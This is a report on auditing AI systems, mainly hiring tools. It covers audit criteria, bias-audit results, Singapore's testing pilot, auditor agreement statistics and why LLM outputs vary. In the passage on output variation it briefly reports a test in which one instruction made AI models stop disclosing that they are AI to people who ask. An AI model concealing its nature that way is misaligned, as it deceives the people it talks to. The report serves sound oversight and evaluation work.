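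*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that the EU needs audits by researchers and campaign groups alongside its formal assessments. This seems sensible, since these groups can choose what to look for and so catch problems that formal assessments miss. Invited auditors can catch other problems because they can look inside the system.

More recent work partly confirms the older criticisms. *Can AI be Accountable?* accepts Birhane and colleagues' warning about audit-washing, but also their evidence that audits can have consequences, such as the British regulator's fine on TikTok for misusing children's data. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic in 2026 partly answer the criticisms, because they show that an evaluator can work with a company's permission and still criticise it. Nobody seems to have repeated the count of 341 studies for later years, so it's hard to know whether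 METR's experience is typical.

### Systems that nobody should use

Some critics would rather ban certain systems than audit them. Auditors normally assume that a company may use a system if it meets the criteria, but these critics think some systems shouldn't be used even then. For example, a tool might score job applicants on their facial expressions in a video interview. If it recommended men and women at equal rates and its owner kept perfect records, it could earn a certificate that made it look respectable, even if facial expressions don't predict who would do the job well.

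A successful audit of a surveillance system could make things worse. If an auditor finds that a face-recognition system at a border works badly on darker skin, the supplier can fix the error and sell a more effective system. Someone who objects to the surveillance itself gains nothing from this. Birhane and colleagues cite critics who fear that audits encourage simplistic technical solutions. They also list moratoriums and abolition among the results campaigners have achieved.

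Supporters of audits can reply that governments need evidence before they ban something, and that investigations like the one into liver transplants provide it. Audit criteria can also address whether a system is needed, though ForHumanity's criteria leave that choice to the employer. Legislators are better placed to decide which uses are unacceptable, and should do so before anyone writes the criteria. They would still have to deal with the much larger number of systems they would not want to ban.

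### What a better audit could fix

Many of these objections apply only to badly designed audits. A regulator could set the target of evaluation, or at least reject one that is too narrow. The law could require auditors to register each audit before it starts and publish the result whatever it is, which would expose the four missing results in the example of ten companies. Minimum qualifications would address the Business Software Alliance's complaint about IVOs, and a clear liability rule would address its complaint about lawsuits.

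The objection that audits are premature is fairly weak for an audit of a CV-screening tool's impact ratio, because American employers have had official guidelines on testing selection methods for decades. It is stronger for an audit of an AI agent that can browse the web and spend money, because auditors agree less on what to measure. A government could reasonably require the first kind of audit now and run trials of the second.

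Other objections apply to every audit, however good. An audit provides no assurance about anything its criteria leave out, as the Rana Plaza collapse showed, and a company can advertise a pass as covering more than it did. An audit also can't make anyone act on its findings. Under Local Law 144, an employer could keep using a CV tool that did badly in its audit, unless another law prohibited it.

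## What an audit should cover

Before an audit starts, someone has to decide what it will cover. Some auditors examine the organisation's controls: who is responsible for the AI system, what they are supposed to check, and whether they checked it. Others test the model. A more ambitious audit examines the whole system in use, including the software around the model and the people who act on its output.

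Auditing controls is fairly cheap, and a software update doesn't always invalidate the findings. Testing a model gives stronger evidence, and if thousands of products use the same model, one good test helps all of them. The reason to audit the whole system is that its parts can each work well enough and still fail together. Suppose the CV tool uses one program to extract text from applicants' files and a model to score that text. If each handles 95% of applicants correctly and their errors are unrelated, together they get only about 90% right (0.95 × 0.95). Both could pass a test with a 95% threshold while nearly one applicant in ten gets a wrong score.

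Davis and colleagues give a much worse example from aviation, the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. In their account, an update to the control software went into service without adequate review, and the pilots lacked training to counter its errors. Testing the software alone would not have exposed the gap in training.

### Eight layers of one system

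The table divides the CV tool and its surroundings into eight layers.

| Layer | Who usually examines it | Evidence an auditor would ask for | Failure the audit could miss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Auditors of controls | The name of the person accountable for bias, and records of decisions they made | Staff know about a fault, but nobody has the authority to fix it |
| Data | Auditors of controls (documents) and model testers (samples) | Where the training data came from, how the firm cleaned them, and a sample | The data contain few older applicants |
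| Model behaviour | Model testers | Test results by group, and a chance to run new tests | Equally good CVs get unequal scores |
| Connected software and tools | Whole-system auditors | Logs of what each program passed to the next, with version numbers | The text extractor drops half of any CV laid out in two columns |
| Human oversight | Auditors of controls (procedures) and whole-system auditors (practice) | Logs of overrides, and time spent watching recruiters work | Recruiters never look past the first page |
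| Deployment setting | Whole-system auditors | The employer's own settings, job types and applicants | The firm tested one cut-off score and the employer uses another |
| Monitoring after release | Auditors of controls | Complaints, dated repeat tests and a log of changes | The tool gets worse after an update |
| Effects on people | Whole-system auditors, if anyone | Interviews and hires by group, and the outcome of appeals | Average scores are even but the interview list is lopsided |

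An audit of controls can address nearly every row, which makes it look more comprehensive than it is. For example, the auditor may find an excellent written procedure for overriding the ranking at a company where no recruiter has ever used it.

No auditor could examine all eight layers thoroughly for a fee that most employers would pay. For the CV tool, it probably makes sense to start with the last row and work backwards. If the interview list is lopsided, the auditor can then look for the layer that caused it. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) similarly argues that evaluations should consider AI's wider impact on users and society, not only its accuracy. But this order would be dangerous for a model that might help someone build a weapon, because the auditor would have to wait for the harm to occur. For such a model, an auditor has to rely more on model tests and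 controls.

### How researchers audit whole systems

Academic work on whole-system audits was still mostly conceptual when Davis and colleagues searched for it in November 2024. Their 2026 review found 58 relevant works, of which 65.5% only proposed or conceptualised an audit. They started with 4,259 works, 77 from their own collections and the rest from a search of six databases for works that mentioned auditing together with AI or machine learning. After software removed duplicates and retracted papers, they screened the titles and abstracts, and two reviewers had to agree before a work was read in full. To qualify, a work had to concern an audit of an AI system and examine how the system's parts fit together or how it fits into its surroundings. They excluded works that weren't in English and standards published by ISO and the engineering association IEEE.

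Davis and colleagues don't count the works that named an external auditor, but the number can't be large. Only 44.8% used the word "auditor", sometimes to mean an employee, and nearly 75% took an internal approach. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. The works listed 33 different qualities to assess, from accuracy to sustainability, and one work alone listed 18.

The reviewers selected these works because they looked beyond the model, yet only 51.7% covered deployment and 48.3% covered how users interact with the system. Just 6.9% assessed oversight, meaning whether someone has clear authority to make decisions about the system and exercises that authority. Some works also treated a test of the model as a test of the system. One was presented as an audit of systems that classify melanomas but measured only the model's performance.

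The review is less informative about commercial practice because academic databases contain few commercial audits. Its search also ended before most of the recent work on AI agents was published, and only 29.3% of its sample covered general-purpose, generative and multi-modal systems. So it shows that researchers hadn't settled on a method by late 2024, although some auditing firms had.

### BABL AI's audits of hiring tools

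BABL AI, an Iowa firm, uses the criterion audit to examine hiring tools under Local Law 144. According to its *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools*, the auditors check the auditee's documents and bias tests without connecting to its software or running the tests themselves. The result is a pass, a fail or a request for minor remediation.

BABL AI sees lower cost and less liability for auditors as advantages of this approach, but it admits that companies can "lie, hide problems, or modify testing results" in ways its auditors can't detect.

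BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) for Harver, whose platform assesses job candidates' personality, cognitive ability and skills, passes the platform on disparate impact, governance and risk assessment. Harver ran the bias tests on about 280 applicants from April and May 2025. The platform recommended 92.6% of the 95 men and 85.0% of the 187 women, an impact ratio of 0.918. American practice treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign (the "four-fifths rule").

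The platform failed to recommend 15.0% of the women and 7.4% of the men, so women missed out about twice as often. With so few applicants this could be chance, but it shows how a lenient cut-off makes the ratio of recommendation rates look better, because that ratio can't fall very far when a tool recommends nearly everyone. Harver's customers can choose their own cut-offs and assessment weights, but the published results cover only one cut-off. An employer that wanted only the top tenth of candidates might get a very different ratio.

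Among men of two or more races, the impact ratio was 0.75. The platform still passed, because the criterion requires the auditee only to explain a ratio below 0.8. This seems reasonable for a group of eight people, six of whom got a recommendation, since one more recommendation would have raised the ratio to 0.875. But in principle a tool could pass the same criterion with a ratio of 0.6 for a group of thousands, if the auditor accepted the explanation.

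BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) examines Eightfold, which scores candidates against the requirements of a job. It covers 21.5 million applications from people whose gender the company knew, and every impact ratio is above 0.9. The calculations by gender leave out another 53 million applications, about 71% of the total, because the applicant's gender was unknown. Employers can calibrate the requirements for each job, but Eightfold ran its test without any specific calibration.

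The Eightfold report also contains inconsistent figures. It gives a scoring rate of 0.599 for men and 0.624 for women, and an impact ratio of 0.932 for men, but dividing 0.599 by 0.624 gives 0.96. Both ratios are well above 0.8, and one of the figures may be a misprint, but the auditors had to check the accuracy of these calculations.

BABL AI states in both reports that the audit doesn't certify the tool as free of bias and that it didn't cover age or disability, among other traits. On governance, the auditee must show that the person or committee accountable for unequal results has real influence over changes to the product and has carried out their duties. The evidence is thinner further down the table, because the published ratios cover only the tool's scores or recommendations, not whom the recruiters interviewed.

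### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), took almost the opposite approach. In February 2025 it launched a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Under the rules in its *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), each application had to be live or on its way to being live, and an outside firm had to test the application itself, not just the underlying model. The exercise also had to focus on technical testing instead of compliance with processes.

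The pilot at Changi General Hospital shows what testing intermediate steps can add to an audit. The hospital's application summarises medical reports and recommends how to monitor each patient. The testing firm, Softserve, compared the final output with an expert's answer. It also compared the facts the model had extracted from the reports with an expert's list, then ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines to see what recommendation should follow. If the final recommendation is wrong, these two extra tests help to show whether the model misread the report or went wrong afterwards. The pilot's organisers point out that a single missing fact, such as the number of polyps in a colonoscopy report, can make an otherwise good summary useless.

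Another pair tested a hiring tool, so its tests can be compared with BABL AI's audits. Mind Interview, a Taiwanese company, uses a language model to score candidates' answers to three interview questions. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025), the testing firm Fairly AI invented candidates of different sexes and races, gave them identical answers and compared their scores. It also checked whether good answers scored above the average and bad ones below it. Fairly AI did not test security because the tool is for internal use.

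Fairly AI generated its own evidence, so Mind Interview had less chance to present flattering numbers. But a test that uses identical answers can show only whether the tool reacts directly to a candidate's sex or race. If women tend to phrase their answers differently and the tool gives that phrasing lower scores, this test would miss it, while BABL AI's figures from real applicants could detect it. Neither method shows what hiring managers do with the scores. An employer that used both would learn a good deal more than from either alone.

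The pilot also showed that working applications are hard to test from the inside. Finding or creating suitable test data was a problem in 13 of the 17 cases. Confidentiality, privacy or security rules hindered testing in five, and in four the testers couldn't trace what happened between the input and the output. Many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours on the work over two to four weeks, and most testers ran only a few hundred test cases.

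Each organisation chose the risks that mattered to it, and the pair then tested some of them. This is sensible for a company that wants to improve its product, but it lets the company under examination largely decide the scope. The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA also didn't ask for the test results, so the pilot can't show how many of the applications did badly. The pilot had no common criteria and no public verdicts. It was outside testing, not an audit, though an independent audit could use it as evidence.

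In July 2025 the pilot became a standing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, with engagements of up to three months, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026. The latest 13 case studies include a hiring assistant and a chatbot that gives junior doctors clinical guidance. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) adds a lack of human oversight to the risks that testers should consider. Participants publish their methods, but the results stay confidential and no participant receives a certificate.

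### Building on a model you can't open

Many companies build their products on someone else's model. For example, PageUp, which sells recruitment software, discloses in its *AI Transparency Statement* that its skills-matching feature uses Anthropic-based models through an Amazon service. Such a company can't normally inspect the model's internals or training data, and neither can its auditor.

Researchers haven't worked out how to audit an AI system's supply chain. Davis and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the works they reviewed discussed suppliers taking part in an audit, and that suppliers and their customers rarely worked together to trace the whole chain. In an ethics audit at the drug company AstraZeneca, outside partners had supplied training data and models, which limited what the company and its auditors could examine. Even a cooperative supplier may not have good records.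 Verma and colleagues report that developers often see documentation as optional and time-consuming, and that datasets from outside vendors are a particular source of inaccuracies.

The deployer can still test its own product. PageUp pays an outside firm, Warden AI, for monthly bias audits by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. Tests like these need only inputs and outputs, and repeating them gives PageUp a chance to notice if a change to the model has altered the results. The deployer can also record the model's version and what each part of the product passed to the next. Those records would have helped the testers in Singapore.

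Some evidence has to come from the supplier, so the deployer needs a contractual right to it. The deployer would also want notice before the model changes, time on the old version while it repeats its tests, and permission for its auditor to read the supplier's own test results and incident reports. A small firm probably won't get these terms, though a large bank might. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, a financial start-up in Argentina, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts and left the company with an online form as its only recourse.

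Small firms would be better served if the supplier commissioned one audit of the model and shared the report with every customer. Trade secrets needn't prevent this. Davis and colleagues note that regulators get full access to audited systems under a joint international programme for medical devices. But a shared audit wouldn't replace a test of each product. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* warns that a model with excellent benchmark scores may still fail once a company connects it to its own data, search tools and safety filters.

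Without the supplier's help, an auditor should conclude only that this version of the product, with these settings, gave these results on these tests. The auditor can't explain why the model scored an applicant as it did, or rule out faults that the tests didn't trigger. These limits are tolerable for the CV tool, because an employer can count whom it interviews and hires, but much less so for rare or hidden faults. A few hundred tests would probably miss a fault that appears once in 10,000 uses.

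The law doesn't yet settle who is responsible for such faults. Davis and colleagues describe the AI Act as ambiguous about how far a company can modify someone else's model before taking on legal duties of its own. A deployer that can't inspect the model's internals could therefore be held responsible for a fault it had no way to find.

### Do good controls predict good behaviour?

Auditing controls makes sense if well-run companies tend to have better-behaved AI systems. This is plausible and testable. One team could audit the controls behind, say, 100 hiring tools. A second team, without seeing those results, would test the tools and track whom the employers interviewed and hired for a year. If tools with good controls treated applicants more evenly, that would show that control audits can help predict how a tool behaves.

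The researchers would have to allow for company size, since a rich company can afford both tidy records and good engineers. They would also need enough companies with poor controls, because a sample in which nearly every company passes leaves little to compare. Ideally they would report the results for each criterion. If keeping a log of overrides predicted fair outcomes and having an ethics committee didn't, auditors could ask for less paperwork.

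The audits and tests described above don't provide this evidence. BABL AI's reports put findings on governance next to impact ratios, but the auditees calculated the ratios, and both tools passed everything. The Singapore pilot tested behaviour but not processes, and its results were kept private. Davis and colleagues don't describe such a comparison in their review, and they say the empirical evidence in the works they reviewed is limited.

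The Sandbox would be a good place to start. If the AI Verify Foundation added a short audit of controls to each engagement and published the results without names, 30 applications would make a small but useful sample. However, companies might be less willing to take part, because confidentiality is presumably one reason they agreed to the tests.

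## Whether one set of criteria can serve every industry

A hospital and a recruitment firm can both keep a log of who overrode their AI system and why, but it wouldn't make sense to give them the same limit on how often the system may be wrong. Supporters of industry-agnostic criteria think most audit requirements can be shared across industries, as the log can, while supporters of sector criteria think the most important ones, like the error limit, need to be set for each industry.

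### How ForHumanity drafts its criteria

Anyone can join ForHumanity and comment word by word on its draft criteria, including the definitions and explanatory notes. Members can also propose new criteria and seek support for their suggestions, which ForHumanity records publicly. ForHumanity considers each suggestion and decides what to change until it "locks" the version.

Objectors have more formal power in European standards bodies, where a country can vote against a draft, than in ForHumanity, where a volunteer can only try to persuade the organisation. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* describes how countries had 12 weeks to comment and vote on the draft of EN 18286, the European standard on quality management. Partner organisations, such as the European Trade Union Confederation, could also comment.

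ForHumanity had more than 3,200 contributors by July 2026, but even a group that large can miss mistakes. Its January 2026 draft on hiring and workplace software, labelled an "EU Compliance Version", allows for systems that infer workers' emotions to deal with fraud, or when the worker opts in. The AI Act bans employers from inferring emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. The draft also lists software for scoring annual reviews under both disciplinary action and coaching, although each category is supposed to have its own criteria. Comments on the draft are meant to catch such errors.

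Most of ForHumanity's criteria state what the company must consider, whom it must consult, who must act, what they must do and where they must record the result. One criterion in ForHumanity's *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0* (2026) requires a team of experts to consult lawyers and assess a proposed AI system for obligations in 12 areas of law, including employment law, equality law and sector-specific law such as health regulation. The team records the obligations in a log, which the auditor inspects.

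### Crossing borders and industries

ForHumanity defers to local law on contested questions, such as which groups an employer must protect from discrimination. An employer operating in two countries might therefore test its CV tool for bias against different groups in each.

This deference has limits. ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) does not let a country drop core requirements such as oversight and transparency. ForHumanity's procurement guidance, which organisations can use worldwide, also excludes emotion recognition and social scoring, citing the AI Act. A company in a country that allows either practice would still have to follow European law on it.

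ForHumanity also uses a placeholder, "Relevant Legal Frameworks", for whatever laws apply to the organisation and the people its system affects. An employer in Paris using the CV tool would list the AI Act, the GDPR and French employment law in its log. An employer in New York would list Local Law 144, and a hospital buying software to read scans would add the law on medical devices. The wording of the criterion would be the same for all three. ForHumanity says the placeholder also saves it from rewriting criteria whenever a country changes its law.

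The drawback is that the company has to do the legal work. Under the manual, top management must ensure that the company has considered every applicable law. An auditor can check this with a yes-or-no question, but answering it may take more legal judgement than anything else in the audit. If the employer's lawyers overlooked a law on age discrimination, the log might still look complete. An auditor who specialises in employment would probably notice the gap, but one who usually audits hospitals might not. The placeholder makes the criteria easier to use across industries, but auditors still need to know the laws that apply in each one.

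A single set of criteria can also become outdated when the technology changes. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) point out in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that in less than a year, ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and gained the ability to interpret and create images. An audit standard written for the first version would soon have been inadequate. They propose a permanent standards board to keep audits up to date.

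ForHumanity already does some of this work. It followed its *EU Automated Employment Decision Tool Use Case List* (2024) with the January 2026 draft, which covers AI agents that complete work without human involvement. But ForHumanity wants official approval for its criteria, which would make them harder to update because only the regulator could then change them. Auditors and companies can appeal against an outdated criterion, but a successful appeal lasts only a year unless ForHumanity extends it.

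### From automation bias to a training log

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to enable the people who oversee it to remain aware of automation bias. Because an auditor can't inspect awareness, ForHumanity asks for training records. For the CV tool, the auditor would compare the course completion log with a list of everyone who oversees the tool, including the recruiters who read its ranking and the manager who can switch it off.

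An auditor could make this check in any industry, and two auditors would probably get the same answer. But the check differs somewhat from the legal duty, which concerns awareness, while the criterion concerns a course and the log may show only attendance. The course can also be short. ForHumanity's awareness training, which covers automation bias and three other topics, takes a minimum of roughly two to three hours a year.

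ForHumanity's *AI Literacy Learning Objectives* (2025) sets a higher standard, though it addresses the Act's separate rule on AI literacy. It recommends that staff who help operate a high-risk system at least take a closed-book test with a minimum pass mark. A test result is better evidence than attendance, but a recruiter could define automation bias correctly and still accept every ranking the system produces. The guidance also suggests tying bonuses to fewer reports of adverse incidents, which could discourage staff from reporting them.

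The employer could instead test whether recruiters resist the bias. It might plant 20 obvious mistakes in practice rankings, such as an excellent candidate near the bottom, and count how many the recruiters correct before and after the course. If they corrected six before and seven after, the course would have achieved almost nothing, even though the training log would be complete.

European standards may move in this direction. DIN, the German standards institute, accepted comments until 7 October 2026 on a draft standard on human oversight. The draft's contents list, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it.

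Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that a duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce, and point out that a system's design and setting can cause automation bias. For example, if the CV tool shows 20 names and hides the rest behind a small button, recruiters will tend to choose from those 20 however well they were trained. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly, instead of only requiring awareness. A test with planted mistakes would suit direct regulation, because it would measure the combined effect of the training and the screen's design.

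### The case for common criteria

Common criteria make it easier to compare companies and learn from the results. If hospitals and employers record human overrides of AI systems in the same way, a regulator can see where people never override the system and ask why. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) argue that the AI Act relies on regulators learning from experience, which requires structured, comparable and traceable evidence. They find that this evidence is still fragmented across organisations, disciplines and uses of AI.

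One audit can also cover several laws and systems. A bank might use AI to screen job applicants, assess loans and answer customers' questions. An auditor could examine its staff training, security and incident reporting once, which would leave more of the budget for testing the three systems. Manheim and colleagues warn against inconsistent standards by pointing to medicines, where differences between national standards led to unnecessary duplication and harmed consumers, especially in poorer countries.

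Auditors are scarce, so it also helps if they can work in more than one industry. Someone who has learned to check incident logs in hospitals can check them at a recruitment firm without much retraining.

Industries also overlap. ForHumanity's hiring and workplace draft covers chatbots that give employees clinical mental health support. An employment specialist might not recognise bad clinical advice, while a medical specialist might not ask whether the employer can find out which employees are depressed. Common criteria on privacy and oversight would at least ensure that someone asks what the employer can find out.

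### The case for sector criteria

A threshold that makes sense in one industry can be dangerous in another. Suppose an auditor uses the four-fifths rule from hiring to judge software that looks for tumours in scans. The software finds 95 of 100 tumours in men and 80 of 100 in women. The ratio is 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.84, so the software passes the rule's threshold of 0.8. But it misses 20 of the women's tumours and five of the men's, so it is four times as likely to miss a woman's tumour.

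A medical criterion would probably limit missed tumours first, then false alarms, so that the software couldn't pass by flagging every patient. The two tools also differ in other ways that affect an audit.

| Question | CV-screening tool | Software that reads scans |
|---|---|---|
| What is a serious error? | Rejecting good applicants, especially if most are from one group | Missing a tumour |
| Can anyone check the result later? | Seldom, because rejected applicants never do the job | Often, through a biopsy or later scans |
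| How soon must a person correct an error? | Before the employer fills the job | Before the patient's condition gets worse |
| Who already oversees it? | Mainly courts and agencies that enforce employment law | Medical device regulators, often before the product goes on sale |

Industries differ in how easily they can check whether an AI system was right, and this affects what evidence an audit can require. A hospital can measure how often its software is right, so a criterion can reasonably require it to. An employer seldom learns how well a rejected applicant would have done, so the same criterion would lead it to use a weaker substitute, such as how often the tool agrees with its recruiters. If the recruiters are biased, a tool that copies them would score well on that measure.

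Another reason for sector criteria is that some industries already have their own regulators. A maker of medical software already has to satisfy specialists who can recognize a dangerous fault. If a general AI auditor defines a serious incident differently, the maker has to keep a second set of records that does little to help patients.

Manheim and colleagues also argue that audit methods and standards should vary with the type of model and application, but they want a single board to oversee the work. These positions are consistent because one board can publish different criteria for systems that assess tumours and systems that assess job applicants.

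### A common core with sector additions

ForHumanity combines the two approaches. The employer would first meet the base criteria in ForHumanity's CORE or AI Act scheme, which cover matters such as risk management, and then the criteria for recruiting and hiring. ForHumanity lists 14 types of software under recruiting and hiring alone, from CV ranking to background checks.

This structure can cover new products without a new scheme for each. For example, ForHumanity's draft describes a workplace "digital twin" as a combination of a digital assistant and an AI agent, and requires it to meet the criteria for both. Similarly, a hospital could share the employer's base criteria and add medical ones.

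The draft European standard on human oversight is also partly layered. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as "not specific to any particular sector", but the draft's contents list includes a separate section for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. That section has requirements for the competence and independence of the people who review matches.

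A common core of criteria with additions for each industry seems best, provided that companies must also meet the additions for their industry. A certificate for the core alone would have much the same weakness as one for a management system. The certificate should therefore name the additions the auditor applied and any relevant ones the auditor left out. If a core criterion conflicts with an industry criterion, the industry criterion should usually take precedence, since the people who wrote it probably know more about the harm.

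### A framework without enough content

In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026), Shea Brown of the auditing firm BABL AI argues that the field is putting too much effort into the wrong part of the problem and that an existing international standard, ISAE 3000, already covers much of what AI auditors need. Accountants use it to give assurance on anything other than historical financial information. It deals with matters such as the auditor's independence, the evidence and the form of the conclusion, and can apply to a hiring tool or a medical one.

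ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Recognised bodies have issued such criteria for financial accounts. For AI systems, auditors mostly have to develop criteria for each audit and decide for themselves whether those criteria are suitable.

Brown's main example is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms. The European Commission based its audit rules on ISAE 3000. According to Brown, auditors could assess procedures, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk, but they struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved because they had few criteria. Each audit firm had to construct criteria from the law and decide what would satisfy them, so two platforms could pass after meeting quite different standards.

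This supports a common framework with different content for each use. Brown notes that bias measures depend on the use, the community and the law, and that performance benchmarks differ between fields. ForHumanity's hiring draft, which lacks tests, is an example of the same gap.

BABL AI sells audits and trains auditors, so it would benefit if governments adopted Brown's approach. The argument is still persuasive, although it may make the framework sound more complete than it is. If ISAE 3000 requires suitable criteria and nobody has written them, an auditor can't audit a system properly, however good the rules on independence are.

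Brown and ForHumanity also disagree about how far the criteria can determine an audit's result. Brown would rather have auditors apply principles using professional judgement than follow a checklist. ForHumanity wants criteria precise enough that different auditors will reach the same result.

### Do binary criteria make auditors agree?

ForHumanity's case is plausible because it gives auditors common definitions, trains them on the criteria and requires them to pass a closed-book exam. But certification bodies still have discretion over what is sufficient, and the manual reports no trial in which several auditors judged the same system separately, so it doesn't show how often they would agree.

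Such a trial would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give 20 auditors the same file of evidence about the CV tool. Ten would use binary criteria, such as whether the employer logs every override, and ten would use looser ones, such as whether the employer's oversight is adequate. If ForHumanity is right, the first ten would agree with one another more often than the second ten. The researchers should repeat the trial with a medical tool, because auditors who agree about a familiar industry might not agree about a new one.

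The results would need careful interpretation, because auditors who pass nearly everything will often agree by chance. Suppose two auditors each check the same 100 criteria and each passes 90. They both pass 82 and both fail two, so they agree on 84%. If each had chosen at random which 90 to pass, they would have agreed on about 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It subtracts that from the actual agreement, then divides the result by the largest possible improvement over chance. Here that gives (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Reporting only the 84% agreement would make the criteria look much more reliable than they were.

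Small disagreements also matter more when a single failure can block a certificate. Suppose a system meets all 100 mandatory criteria, but an auditor has an independent 1% chance of wrongly failing it on each one. The system then has about a 37% chance of passing (0.99^100). Two such auditors working separately would reach different verdicts about 46% of the time (2 × 0.366 × 0.634), even though they would agree on about 98% of individual criteria.

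Real audits should do better than this, because an auditor would normally check a failed criterion again before refusing a certificate. But ForHumanity's rule against giving the company feedback during the audit could make some mistakes harder to catch. A short review before the final decision, in which the company could point to evidence the auditor had overlooked, would help correct wrongful failures but not wrongful passes, which the company has no reason to mention.

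Researchers should also report agreement separately for each criterion, because an average would hide disagreement about some of them. Auditors will probably agree about whether 12 recruiters took a course, but less often about whether the employer has identified every relevant law.

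## How to audit a system whose outputs vary

Two auditors who agree about every document can still reach opposite verdicts if the system behaves differently for each. Suppose the CV tool runs on a language model and gives the same applicant 71 points on Monday and 68 on Tuesday. If the employer interviews everyone who scores 70 or more, Monday's auditor sees an invitation and Tuesday's sees a rejection. Engineers call a system non-deterministic if it can give different outputs for the same input.

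An auditor can measure how often a system with varying outputs goes wrong, but it takes a lot of tests. Knowing why the outputs vary also helps, because some causes are much easier to remove than others.

### Why the same question gets different answers

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same input should produce the same output.

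Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

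The cause is rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change its result. A computer evaluates (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 as 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) as 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests in one batch, and the batch size affects the order of the sums. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer depends on that token. An applicant's score could therefore depend on how busy the server was.

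Hardware can also affect test results. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Across the 12, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points on a 30-question maths competition and about 1 point on a longer maths test. More precise arithmetic removed nearly all of this variation. These were small, older models, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

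Wording often has a larger effect. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tested whether 17 text models and six speech models disclose that they are AI when someone asks. The phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variance in responses, and the choice of model only 10–18%. UK AISI also found that adding one instruction not to disclose cut the disclosure rate to below 30% even in the best models. An employer who adds "prefer candidates who can start immediately" to the CV tool's instructions might change the ranking more than expected, and so might a new program for extracting text from CVs.

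The last cause is hard for an auditor to see. Many products reach their model through an endpoint, an online address run by a provider that can change the model without telling anyone. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers hourly over more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were at OpenAI, and 34 affected models that anyone can download, which users might expect to be the most stable. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two didn't reply.

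Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026). For one of the eight, the provider confirmed in its changelog that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. Providers can also miss changes in their own systems. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to one model.

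### Humanity's First Exam

An applicant needs the tool to get the answer right every time, but most tests of AI models report how often they are right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) measured both. It used 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout. The researchers ran every question six times on each of 18 models.

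The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. A stricter measure groups the four versions of each question into a family, and counts the family only if the model gives 16 correct answers in a row, four to each version. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries, but 29.4 points behind on whole families.

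Across the models, roughly half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a family of four versions of a question, it usually failed on just one version and answered the other three perfectly. An auditor who tested only one version of each question would often have missed the problem.

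These figures don't show how often a CV tool will fail, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. People also gave inconsistent answers. Four people tried the original question in each of the 136 families, and all four got it right in only 86. A criterion that requires a perfect record may therefore hold an AI system to a higher standard than the recruiters it replaces.

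### How many clean tests are enough?

The auditor first has to define a failure. For the CV tool, a failure might be a score that changes by more than five points when the auditor changes only the applicant's name. The auditor then repeats this test on many CVs and counts the failures.

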